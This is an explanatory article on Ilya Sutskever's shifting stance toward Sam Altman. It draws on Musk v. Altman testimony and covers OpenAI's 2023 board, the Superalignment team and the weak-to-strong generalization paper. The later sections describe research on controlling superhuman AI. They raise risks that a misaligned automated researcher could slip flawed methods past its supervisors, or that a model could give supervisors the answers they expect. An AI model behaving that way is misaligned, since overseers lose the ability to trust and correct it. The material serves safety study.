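# Ilya Sutskever's changing position at OpenAI before and during the November 2023 firing of Sam Altman

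## Sutskever, OpenAI's research organisation and its board at the start of 2023

Ilya Sutskever is a computer scientist who co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in 2015 and served as its chief scientist until May 2024. On 17 November 2023, he and three other directors voted to fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. Three days later, Sutskever signed a letter in which nearly all of OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, and Altman had his job back within the week. People have attributed Sutskever's conduct to his fears about advanced AI, his belief that Altman lied, and a grievance over his shrinking role. Testimony and documents from Musk v. Altman, a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk brought against Altman and the company, now allow a closer check of those explanations.

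### Career before 2023

Sutskever was born in Gorky in the Soviet Union in 1986, grew up in Jerusalem and moved to Canada at sixteen. At the University of Toronto he studied under Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples by adjusting large numbers of internal weights, instead of following rules written by a programmer. In 2012 Sutskever, Hinton and Alex Krizhevsky built AlexNet, a network that recognised objects in photographs so much better than its rivals that most of the field soon took up the same approach. Sutskever joined Google the next year and worked with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le on sequence-to-sequence learning, in which a network reads one string of words and writes another, such as a translation.

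Sutskever left Google at the end of 2015 for OpenAI, then a new nonprofit research lab. According to Fortune (2023), Musk played a key part in recruiting him, and the contest over him was a big reason Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page are no longer friends. Sutskever told the court in 2026 that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). At OpenAI he argued that neural networks keep improving with more data and more compute (the processing capacity, mainly of GPU chips, needed to train and run AI models). The company's GPT language models, and later ChatGPT, grew out of that idea.

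By the start of 2023, Sutskever was a co-founder of OpenAI, its chief scientist and a member of its board. He worked for Altman but, as a director, could vote on whether Altman kept his job.

### Who ran what

Altman ran the company as a whole and dealt with its investors, above all Microsoft. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, chaired the board and was president, a post OpenAI created for him in May 2022 (OpenAI, 2022). In the announcement, OpenAI mentioned his "personal coding contributions" alongside company strategy and said he was working on training its flagship AI systems. Brockman therefore did hands-on technical work in the part of the company where Sutskever was the senior scientist. In a message OpenAI published on Altman's return in November 2023, Altman called Brockman and himself "partners in running this company" and admitted that they had never worked out how to show this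 on the org chart. It cannot always have been obvious to researchers on a large training run whether the chief scientist or the president had more authority.

Mira Murati came from the product side. She was vice president of applied AI and partnerships in 2022, according to GeekWire, and chief technology officer by the time Altman was fired. Jakub Pachocki was a senior researcher whose rise during 2023 weakened Sutskever's position, and by November he was head of research. Brad Lightcap oversaw finance, legal, people and operations.

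OpenAI split its work between Research, which trained new models, and Applied, which turned them into products and ran them. Those products were ChatGPT and the API, a service through which other companies' software sends requests to OpenAI's models. Both parts of the company faced financial pressure before ChatGPT existed. According to notes Murati wrote at the time, which came up in her deposition, the most-cited goal inside the company in 2022 was $100 million in revenue. Altman had told employees that Microsoft's leaders wanted OpenAI to reach that figure before they would justify the next investment, of as much as $10 billion. OpenAI responded by expanding its sales effort and its business with large companies.

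OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it had 100 million users within two months. Altman described it as a "research preview" built on existing technology, so it was no great scientific step for Research, but it greatly changed Applied's work. By late January 2023, GeekWire reports, Altman was telling Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that ChatGPT had 6 million daily users, the most OpenAI could serve, and that OpenAI had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Microsoft's $10 billion investment came that same month, and OpenAI introduced a $20 subscription on 1 February.

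The shortage also affected Research, because chips serving ChatGPT's users could not train the next model at the same time. Before ChatGPT's release, Applied had a smaller claim on OpenAI's compute than Research did, as might be expected at a research lab. Afterwards, Applied had paying customers, people waiting for access and an investor asking how many subscriptions it had sold.

Two directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, testified that nobody told them about ChatGPT's release in advance and that they learned of it from screenshots on social media. McCauley called this "extremely concerning". Toner was less surprised because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Altman answered that the board had discussed a chat product for months, but conceded that he had probably not sent an email about this release.

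### What the board could do

A nonprofit, OpenAI, Inc., controlled the company, and its board had final authority over everything OpenAI did. The nonprofit's mission was to safely build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, bylaws of January 2016 let a majority of the directors add or remove board members by written consent, without a formal meeting or advance warning. The same majority could dismiss the chief executive, since nonprofit boards hire and fire the people who run the organisation, as Digital Planet's *OpenAI is a nonprofit-corporate hybrid* explains. The board had nine directors at the start of 2023, so a removal took five votes. Three directors left during the year, which reduced the number to four. The remaining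 six were Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors who did not work at the company: Adam D'Angelo, co-founder of the question-and-answer site Quora; McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre. The three independent directors were one vote short of a majority, which Sutskever's vote would give them.

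Investors had no vote on any of this. When OpenAI set up its profit-making arm, Brockman and Sutskever wrote that investors and employees all signed agreements putting the company's charter first, even at the expense of their own financial stakes. Microsoft had approval rights over mergers, distributions to partners and changes of structure, but no seat on the board. Its practical power came from supplying capital and, as Fortune (2023) pointed out in the days after the firing, from being able to withhold the computing resources that OpenAI's technology ran on.

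### The evidence and its gaps

OpenAI's announcement on 17 November 2023 gave no details of Altman's conduct (OpenAI, 2023), and reporters relied mostly on unnamed sources for the rest. The Economist called the directors' reasons "murky" and guessed that they were worried new products were outpacing safety. That guess became the common version of the story, but it was made in a week when the four directors had explained almost nothing.

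Two books of 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, gave much fuller accounts, but both appeared before Sutskever testified. Lawyers questioning him under oath later showed him an article by Hagey from The Wall Street Journal of 28 March 2025. He said he had never spoken to her for it, but he confirmed what she wrote about his waiting for the right moment to act and corrected a sentence about how he had expected the staff to react. Her reporting holds up fairly well on this evidence, though two sentences are a small sample.

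The better evidence comes from the lawsuit. In July 2025, magistrate judge Thomas Hixson ordered OpenAI to hand over documents about the firing (MLex, *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing*, 2025). On 1 October 2025, lawyers questioned Sutskever under oath in a pretrial deposition in San Francisco. Excerpts became public about two years after the events they describe, when Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* reported on them in The Information.

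The *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, a plain-text copy of those excerpts posted online, contains about thirty of more than 350 pages: 128 to 132, 166 to 169, 300 to 312 and a last stretch from page 349. On page 168, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asks why the board decided to resign and reinstate Altman. Sutskever asks whether Molo means the board's reasons or his own, and Molo says the board's. Page 169 has no answer, and the next page in the copy is 300.

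Molo wanted the case against Altman on the record, and his questions in the early pages concern the 52-page memo that Sutskever wrote about Altman for the independent directors. Sarah Eddy, for OpenAI, wanted to show the weaknesses of that case, and she asked most of the questions on pages 300 to 312. Sutskever agreed under her questioning that much of his information came from Murati and that he had not checked it with the people concerned. Reading only one of these sections would give a lopsided picture. Sutskever was also recalling events almost two years old, and he often said that he did not remember.

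In January 2026 the court unsealed thousands of pages of exhibits. *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (Heath, 2026) lists partial depositions of Altman, Brockman, Murati, Nadella, Toner and McCauley, along with Sutskever's. The exhibits also include messages from the days of the firing, including an email of 19 November 2023 in which Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, explained to colleagues what had happened. These messages have an advantage over testimony because their writers did not yet know how things would end. But Musk's side chose the exhibits, and GeekWire, whose reporters went through more than 200 of them, calls the set a partial record selected to support his claims.

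The trial came last. It ran for three weeks in Oakland in spring 2026 and ended in a ruling against Musk, as KQED's *Musk v. Altman Was Peak Silicon Valley Theatrics* notes. Sutskever testified on 11 May, and press accounts of that day differ. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports that he collected evidence against Altman for about a year, while the coverage on Wang's live page says months. In his deposition, Sutskever said that he had *considered* Altman's removal for at least a year, and that he collected the screenshots after one or more of the independent directors asked for them. The sworn deposition text is the safer guide, and it makes it seem less likely that he spent a year building a file.

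### What the witnesses stood to gain

Sutskever is still one of OpenAI's largest individual shareholders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sutskever Says His OpenAI Stake Worth About $7 Billion* (2026). Heath puts Sutskever's vested shares, those already fully his, at $4 billion when the board fired Altman. At the trial, Reuters reported, Sutskever valued his stake at about $5 billion as of November 2025 and about $7 billion in May 2026. At his deposition, his lawyer, Simona Agnolucci, had told him not to give any number. Musk's lawyers argued that the stake might influence his testimony, and on 17 October 2025 the court ordered him to disclose it, as Hemmadi (2025) reported in *Court in Musk suit orders Sutskever to disclose OpenAI stake*. The order also covered a second memo, about Brockman. Sutskever called the order "clearly erroneous" and a breach of his financial privacy, according to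 Calcalist's *Ilya Sutskever pushes back against Musk in OpenAI lawsuit*. On 31 October, MLex (2025) reported, the district judge upheld at least the order to produce the memo.

On the last pages of the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says that he has received no bills for the case and that OpenAI is "probably" paying his legal fees, because he does not know who else would be. He denies that anyone at OpenAI told him to hire his lawyers, or that he has discussed the lawsuit with anyone there.

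This gave him a reason to want OpenAI to win. Musk was seeking $150 billion in damages from OpenAI and Microsoft, along with the removal of Altman and Brockman, and a verdict on that scale could have reduced the value of Sutskever's shares. His testimony that nobody had promised to keep OpenAI a nonprofit should therefore get somewhat less weight, because it helped the company. His testimony that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" is more believable because it went against the company's interests. Sutskever also has a reputation to protect when he explains why he started the effort to remove Altman, which failed within days.

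It is harder to say whether his shares also influenced him in November 2023. The Digital Planet article called it unsurprising that all three paid executives on the board eventually backed Altman, while the three unpaid directors had voted him out. It is fair to suspect a financial motive, but Sutskever owned the same shares when he voted to fire Altman on the Friday. Asked about the Saturday, he testified that he had not been concerned about losing his equity.

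Other witnesses had as much at stake or more. Brockman, whom the board removed as chair on the day it fired Altman, told the court that his shares were worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Altman was defending his job and his reputation. Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over the firing when Altman returned, and their accounts partly defend that decision. Toner told the jury of "a pattern of behavior" and no single cause, Fortune (2026) reported. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo about Altman, and she became interim chief executive when the board fired him.

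Microsoft wanted Altman reinstated or, failing that, wanted to hire him and the staff. It had committed some $13 billion to OpenAI, and it heard of the firing 10 to 15 minutes before Altman did. By Saturday evening its lawyers had prepared the papers for a new subsidiary that could take in the team, at a cost Nadella later confirmed as roughly $25 billion. Nadella denied at the trial that he had demanded Altman's reinstatement. But he and Scott approved and rejected candidates for the new board in text messages that week, which suggests that Microsoft was more than a bystander. Scott was part of this effort when he wrote his email explaining the firing. The email is an early account by a well-connected executive, but he had every reason to see the directors' decision as a mistake.

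## His early doubts about Altman and a board that could not act on them

### The "Honest Thoughts" email of 2017

On 20 September 2017, six years before the firing, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman an email titled "Honest Thoughts", which Brockman also signed. The four men had spent weeks negotiating over a for-profit version of OpenAI and were close to a deal.

The founders wanted a for-profit because they needed computers and doubted that a nonprofit could raise enough money for them. In July 2017 Sutskever told Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, and that the hardware for AGI might eventually cost less than $10 billion. By September, according to correspondence OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Musk was asking for a majority of the shares, the post of chief executive and "initial control" of the company, though he said his control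 would change quickly.

The email's main complaint was that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Sutskever and Brockman feared he would keep that control whatever his intentions at the time. They were kinder to Altman. They wrote that he had always had an answer when they were stuck, and that he had "stood his ground" on the long-term control of AGI when they were ready to drop the subject. But they told him they had not been able to trust his judgments fully "because we don't understand your cost function". In machine learning, a cost function is the quantity a system is trained to minimise, so they meant that they could not tell what Altman wanted. They said the title of chief executive mattered a great deal to him and that his reasons for wanting it had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and "How does it connect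 to your political goals?"

They also admitted keeping these worries to themselves for fear of losing both men as partners. They had decided this was a mistake only the day before, while considering their final commitment. Sutskever acted somewhat similarly in 2023, when he kept his concerns from Altman for a long time and then moved abruptly.

Musk answered within ten minutes that the discussions were over. Altman wrote that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" But Shivon Zilis, who carried messages between Musk and the others and later joined OpenAI's board, told Musk on 22 September that Altman had "lost a lot of trust" in Brockman and Sutskever. She said he had found their messages inconsistent and at times childish, and wanted ten days away to work out how far he could trust them. Her note is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection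 of the released correspondence.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, questioned Altman about the 2017 email at the trial on 12 May 2026. Asked what the "political goals" were, Altman said he had been thinking of running for governor of California (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Molo used the same passage to suggest that Altman had a "fixation" with being chief executive (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Altman's answer explains the political goals but not why he wanted the title. The rest of the email was less useful to Molo because it was harder on Musk than on Altman. OpenAI had published the full text in December 2024 to make a case against Musk.

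The email shows that Sutskever and Brockman had serious concerns about Altman as early as 2017, as Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* concluded, but it is weak evidence about 2023. Brockman shared those doubts in 2017, yet he resigned in protest when the board fired Altman. The email does not accuse Altman of lying, and they sent it to Altman himself in the hope of continuing to work with him. Altman told the jury that he had "really wanted to stand up for Greg and Ilya" when Musk proposed how to divide the shares, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported. Only the email's narrower complaint, that Altman's stated reasons kept changing, came back in 2023.

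### Dario Amodei's conditions

Sutskever's next known complaint about Altman involves Dario Amodei, a vice president at OpenAI who left to found a rival AI company, Anthropic. The episode must have happened before 29 December 2020, when OpenAI (2020) announced Amodei's departure, but Sutskever wrote it up only in autumn 2023, in the Altman memo. He listed it as "Dario versus Greg, Ilya" under the heading "Pitting People Against Each Other". Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and to have Brockman fired, and Sutskever wrote that Altman had not taken a firm position.

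According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, asked Sutskever why he blamed Altman for something Amodei had done. He answered that he was faulting Altman "for not accepting or rejecting Dario's conditions". He conceded that he did not know precisely what the conditions were, but his overall sense was that they were unfair and that Altman should have rejected them outright.

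eWeek's *Inside the AI Breakup That Turned Into a $300 Billion Rivalry*, which summarises a 2026 Wall Street Journal report, gives a different version. In it, Altman assured Amodei that Brockman and Sutskever would have no authority over him, but Amodei later learned of an informal agreement that gave "both parties the power to fire him". In 2020 Altman accused the Amodeis of organising negative feedback about him to the board, and the meeting ended in shouting. According to eWeek, Amodei would stay only if he reported directly to the board and never worked with Brockman again, and OpenAI rejected both conditions.

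These accounts disagree about whether Amodei ever got an answer. They may describe different moments, with Altman putting off an early demand and refusing a later one. Neither is strong evidence, since eWeek was summarizing another outlet's reporting, and Sutskever was writing about three years later and admitted he had only a vague idea of the terms. Both accounts describe Altman's habit of avoiding telling one senior colleague something that another would hate to hear.

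Sutskever had a personal stake in the conflict and named himself as one side of it. If Amodei had taken charge of all research, Sutskever would have lost much of his authority as chief scientist. The episode is therefore consistent both with the view that he objected to how Altman managed people and with the view that he minded most when his own position was at stake. It doesn't establish when he turned against Altman, because he may have gone back to it in 2023 while looking for examples of a pattern.

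### "At least a year"

In the deposition, Eddy asked Sutskever how long he had been planning to propose Altman's removal. He said "planning" was the wrong word "because it didn't seem feasible". When she asked how long he had been considering it, he said, "At least a year."

Sutskever's estimate of a year means he began considering Altman's removal around November 2022, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. If he remembered correctly, this was before ChatGPT succeeded, before OpenAI gave him a new safety team to lead and before he lost ground in research to Jakub Pachocki, so none of those things can have prompted it. But he gave this round number almost two years after the firing, and an error of a few months would move the start into the winter when ChatGPT took off. The estimate suits him in that it makes his loss of standing in 2023 look less important, but it also means he worked under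 Altman for a year while wondering how to get rid of him. He did not say what first made him consider it.

Some reports of his trial testimony made this sound like a more deliberate campaign. Reuters reported that he gathered evidence for about a year, but the same story also says he had been *thinking* about taking action for at least a year. Bloomberg reported that he had been "thinking about concerns" with Altman's leadership for about a year. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* says he helped collect evidence but doesn't say for how long.

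The testimony supports the claim that Sutskever "considered removing Altman for at least a year", but not that he spent a year collecting proof, since he gathered the screenshots only after he had begun talking to the independent directors. Those talks had gone on "for months" by the time of the vote, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Inside OpenAI’s crisis over the future of artificial intelligence*. He had been talking to Mira Murati for longer. Reuters reports that he said at the trial that they had discussed removing Altman "for a long time". A reporter in the courtroom could easily have conflated the year of considering, the talks with Murati and the memo.

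### Three departures

Sutskever testified that a change in the board made removing Altman feasible. He had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam", which happened through "a sequence of rapid departures". He could not recall who had left or why.

Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, was the first to leave the board. He had invested in OpenAI and advised it since 2015. In March 2023 he announced that he was leaving to avoid conflicts of interest, because his venture capital firm was funding companies that paid for OpenAI's tools (Dastin, *OpenAI’s long-time backer Reid Hoffman leaves board*). Hoffman had also co-founded Inflection AI, which was building a competing chatbot. According to Semafor's *Reid Hoffman was privately unhappy about leaving OpenAI’s board* (2023), Altman had asked him to leave and insisted on it. If so, Altman helped shrink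 the board that later dismissed him.

According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, Zilis, an executive at Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink, resigned on 23 March. She gave no public reason. Commentators have pointed to her children with Musk as a conflict of interest, but Loeber rightly treats this as speculation. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman from Texas, left in July to run for president. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loses Director With Exit of Republican Hopeful Hurd* (2023) reported his exit on 13 July and counted him as the third director to leave that year.

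Hoffman's LinkedIn profile lists his departure in January instead of March. The discrepancy doesn't change the number of votes needed for a majority, which is five on a board of either eight or nine. That number fell to four only when the board went from eight directors to seven.

| Period in 2023 | Directors | Votes for a majority | Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner together |
|---|---|---|---|
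| Before Hoffman and Zilis left | 9 | 5 | One vote short |
| Late March to mid-July | 7 | 4 | Enough |
| After Hurd left | 6 | 4 | Enough |

The four directors who removed Altman in November could therefore have done it in late March, almost eight months earlier. Hurd's departure did not lower the number of votes they needed, and on paper it made removal a little harder. With seven directors, any four of the five people other than Altman and Brockman were enough, so one of the five could refuse. With six, Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner all had to agree. In 2017, while describing the board he wanted, Musk had assured Sutskever that there is "basically never" a real battle in which one director's vote is pivotal, but on the board OpenAI had after July 2023, any one of the four could have saved Altman.

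So the balance of votes alone does not explain why Sutskever waited. He may have counted Hurd as a friend of Altman's, and a single friendly director could have ended the effort by calling Altman. But Sutskever did not name Hurd, and even with Hurd on Altman's side, the friendly directors would have been three out of seven. By Sutskever's own test, the board was ready in March, provided he already thought the other three directors could be persuaded.

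It is quite possible that he did not yet know them well enough to think so. He testified that before he spoke to Toner about Altman's management, he had dealt with her "not too frequently" in 2023, and that the same was true of McCauley, whom he saw at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings. He would have had to raise firing the chief executive with people he barely knew, any of whom might refuse or tell others. This seems to explain his inaction in the spring and summer better than the number of board seats does. Still, if he had wanted Altman gone since 2022, it is hard to see why he would not have started sounding them out once there could be enough votes to remove him. Perhaps he did want it, but not badly enough to take the risk until something else happened later in the year. His testimony about the board is consistent with that, so it does not rule out that his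 shrinking role in research finally moved him to act, even if his doubts were older.

### Beside Altman in public

None of this was visible from outside. In March 2023, the month the threshold fell to four votes, Sutskever posed with Altman, Brockman and Murati for a group portrait that Fortune (2024) called "iconic". On 5 June he and Altman appeared together at Tel Aviv University in Israel, where Sutskever had grown up. By his own account, he had by then been considering Altman's removal for at least six months.

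These appearances are weak evidence of either loyalty or deceit. Sharing a stage with the chief executive is part of a chief scientist's job, and any open coolness would have warned Altman. Sutskever may even have been sincere, since a person can doubt a colleague's honesty and still believe in their shared work. But OpenAI's employees saw the same pictures as everyone else, so they had little reason to expect that he would help fire Altman before the end of the year.

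## The launch of Superalignment in July 2023

On 5 July 2023, a month after Sutskever and Altman appeared together in Tel Aviv, OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team that would try to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves. In AI research, "alignment" means making an AI system do what people intend, and "super" refers to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any human. Sutskever led the team with Jan Leike, OpenAI's head of alignment. Until then, Sutskever had worked mainly on making neural networks more capable.

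### Why Sutskever turned to safety research

Karen Hao gives the fullest account of the change in *Empire of AI*, for which she interviewed about 90 current and former OpenAI employees. Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?* reprints long passages from the version she published in The Atlantic in May 2025. Sutskever had long thought that AGI was inevitable, she writes, and by the summer of 2023 he thought it was close. Her sources for this were Geoffrey Hinton, his doctoral supervisor, and a second person who knew his thinking. Sutskever had begun to spend about half his time on safety, and people around him found him more excited and more afraid than before.

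That summer, Sutskever was explaining his plans to a group of new researchers when he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied, adding that going inside would be optional. Two other people told Hao that he often mentioned the bunker.

Sutskever said the shelter was meant to protect the scientists who built AGI, because he expected governments everywhere to want the technology badly. Fortune (2025) called it a "doomsday shelter", which wrongly suggests a refuge from AI. The story is good evidence that he took the arrival of AGI literally, but it is little evidence of whether he feared losing control of it.

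Sutskever addressed that fear in *Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, on his hopes and fears*, an interview MIT Technology Review published in October 2023. When the interviewer asked why he was no longer focused on building OpenAI's next flagship models, he said his new priority was to stop a superintelligence from going rogue.

Sutskever argued that if a human brain can do something, a large enough artificial neural network could do something similar. He pointed to AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, as an example of ability beyond the human range. In the second game it made a move that commentators took for a blunder but that turned out to be a winning one. Sutskever asked the interviewer to imagine that level of insight "across everything". He expected someone to build such a system, whether or not it was OpenAI, and said he was working on safety for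 his "own self-interest". He thought too few leading machine-learning researchers were working on how to keep such a system safe.

He also said that AGI "stopped being a dirty word" among researchers because of ChatGPT, although before its release he hadn't known whether it was any good. He did not say that ChatGPT had changed his own mind, but the timing is consistent with that. He had believed in AGI for years, and he moved to safety research within eight months of ChatGPT's release.

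His idea of a safe superintelligence differed somewhat from his team's official plan, which aimed to make AI systems follow human intent. He told MIT Technology Review that the "gold standard" would be a machine that looks on people as parents look on their children, and parents look after a small child without taking its orders. In another interview, released that July, he compared controlling a superintelligence to keeping a nuclear reactor from melting down. *Ilya Sutskever’s thoughts on AI safety (July 2023)*, a commentary on that interview, described his emphasis as compatible with OpenAI's documents but "rather different".

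The day after the board fired Altman, Fortune (2023) looked for clues to Sutskever's motives in the October interview, where he had explained his fears about AI at length but had not criticised Altman or OpenAI's products. Hao's sources, however, told her that by mid-2023 Sutskever had lost faith in OpenAI under Altman, because he thought Altman's behaviour was slowing research and making sound decisions about safety less likely. They spoke after the firing, which may have affected how they remembered that summer. But their account fits Sutskever's testimony that he had been considering Altman's removal since about the end of 2022. It also suggests that he was worried about OpenAI's technical progress as well as its safety.

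### The problem and the four-year plan

Sutskever and Leike set out the team's task in OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). They wrote that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and could lead to human extinction, and that nobody knew how to control it. Companies then aligned their models mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and further training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. This depends on people being able to tell good answers from bad ones. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, reviewers cannot reliably judge whether the code is safe to run, so training on their ratings no longer teaches the model the right behavior.

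The plan was to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person. OpenAI would then run it on a very large amount of compute, and it would help align more powerful systems, one generation after another. Sutskever and Leike listed three steps for making the first such automated researcher trustworthy:

1. Develop a training method that works on tasks people cannot judge. AI systems would help people evaluate other AI systems, which the field calls scalable oversight. The team would also study how a model trained on tasks people can check behaves on tasks they can't.
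2. Validate the trained model. Automated tools would search for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble in the model's internal workings.
3. Stress-test the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models and seeing whether the tools catch them.

Leike did not claim to know how to align a system vastly smarter than people. He thought that aligning the next generation of models was much easier, and that those models could then help align the generation after.

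The AI blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, welcomed the commitment but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan, because he could not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier. One difficulty is that people would have to trust the automated researcher before they could use its work. If it were misaligned, it might propose methods with flaws that its supervisors could not spot. The second and third steps are meant to deal with this and would probably help, but a tool that catches models the team deliberately misaligned may still miss one that became misaligned by accident.

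Other critics rejected the premise. Abeba Birhane, who worked on AI accountability at Mozilla, complained of "grandiose sounding yet vacuous words". Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, well-known critics of the large AI companies, also mocked the announcement.

Sutskever and Leike gave themselves four years, until mid-2027, to solve the core technical problems. They called the goal "incredibly ambitious" and said success would include convincing other machine-learning and safety researchers that the problem was solved. The team lasted a little over ten months, so its work was never judged by that standard.

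The Superalignment team's work was separate from OpenAI's existing efforts on the safety of current products, such as preventing misuse, bias and disinformation. Another internal body, the Deployment Safety Board, reviewed new models for risk before release. Sutskever was leading OpenAI's research on the dangers of future systems, but that role did not put him in charge of deciding whether the next version of ChatGPT was safe to release.

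### Weak-to-strong generalization

The team published its first major paper, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), in December 2023, a month after the firing. Sutskever and his eleven co-authors looked for a way to study the supervision of superhuman AI before any existed. They used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a much larger one in place of the superhuman system.

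The researchers first trained the small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, some of which it got wrong. They then trained the large model on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the large model on the correct answers, which gave a ceiling for how well it could do.

The large model might simply learn to copy the small one's mistakes. But it has already learned a great deal from its original training text, perhaps including how to do the task well. In that case the labels need only point it to the right task, and it can do better than its supervisor. Burns and colleagues measured how much better with a score they called performance gap recovered (PGR):

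PGR = (result − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

Suppose the weak supervisor gets 60% of answers right, and the large model would get 90% right if it were trained on correct labels. If the large model scores 84% after training on the weak supervisor's labels, it has gained 24 of a possible 30 points, so its performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.8. A PGR of 0 means that the large model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that the flawed labels worked as well as correct ones. A model that gains 4 of a possible 5 points also has a PGR of 0.8.

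The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much compute to train as the smallest. The results varied a lot by task.

| Task | Gap recovered with plain training on weak labels | Improvement tested | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of language questions | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50% for the largest models | Rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers | Median rose from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest supervisor and largest model |
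| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, but up to 40% or more when the two models were closer in size | Passing the labels through models of intermediate size | Clear gains, mostly for larger models |
| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations, without the human ratings | Gain of roughly 10 to 20 percentage points |

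The confidence method worked because it let the large model's predictions differ from a label when there was good reason. With plain training and a very weak supervisor, the large model often improved at first and then got worse as it learned to copy the supervisor's errors. Surprisingly, larger models copied fewer of these errors than smaller ones.

For chess, the researchers had a small model teach a slightly larger one, which taught a larger one still. This helped because weak supervision in chess worked well only when the two models were close in size. The method helped little with the language questions and not at all with predicting people's preferences.

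The poor result on preferences matters most for Superalignment's purpose. Of the three tasks, predicting human preferences was the closest to how companies align their systems, because RLHF uses a reward model that predicts those preferences. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work badly on superhuman models without further advances. They described their methods as proofs of concept and did not recommend using them in real products.

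They also gave two reasons why even these results might be too optimistic. First, a future system trained on human writing will be very good at predicting what a person would say, so it could easily learn to give the answer its supervisor expects instead of the best one it could produce. The large models in the experiments had no such practice at imitating small models. Second, the large models' training data probably included human discussions of many of the test tasks, which made their knowledge easier to draw out. Superhuman knowledge would not appear in the training text.

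The researchers began to address the second problem by using AlexNet, the 2012 image network that Sutskever had helped build, to supervise newer vision models that had learned from images without labels. The newer models did much better than AlexNet. Another limitation is that while developing their methods, the researchers repeatedly checked them against correct answers, which people supervising a superhuman system may not have. The team did hold back GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks during development.

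The models in these experiments are now old, but researchers still study the question. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) explains mathematically when the method works. For tasks that involve sorting examples into categories, it proves upper and lower limits on the stronger model's errors, and finds that the main constraints are the quality of the weak supervisor and the training objective. The supervisor has to be fairly accurate, and its confidence has to match how often it is right. Too much training on the supervisor's labels makes the stronger model copy its mistakes, as the OpenAI team had seen. The paper also proves that, under certain assumptions, the stronger model beats its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree.

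This supports the idea behind the confidence method but is less encouraging for Superalignment's larger goal. Humans would be the weak supervisors of a superintelligence, and on the hardest tasks their judgments might be inaccurate and their confidence might not match their accuracy.

### What happened to the 20% of compute

OpenAI promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This meant a fifth of what the company had secured by July 2023, so if its total compute later doubled, the promised amount would be only a tenth of the new total. TIME and MIT Technology Review both described the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing resources, which makes it sound more generous. It was still a large commitment. The New Yorker later estimated that it could have been worth more than $1 billion, and Leike wrote at the time that it was "not a small amount", according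 to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

The pledge also left the timing open. One source in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) said the team never learned whether it would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or very little until the last year. Under the last interpretation, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing for three years without technically breaking its promise.

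Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of OpenAI's July 2023 compute. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips in between. Senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati was among those who made the decisions. One of Kahn's sources said the shortage held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

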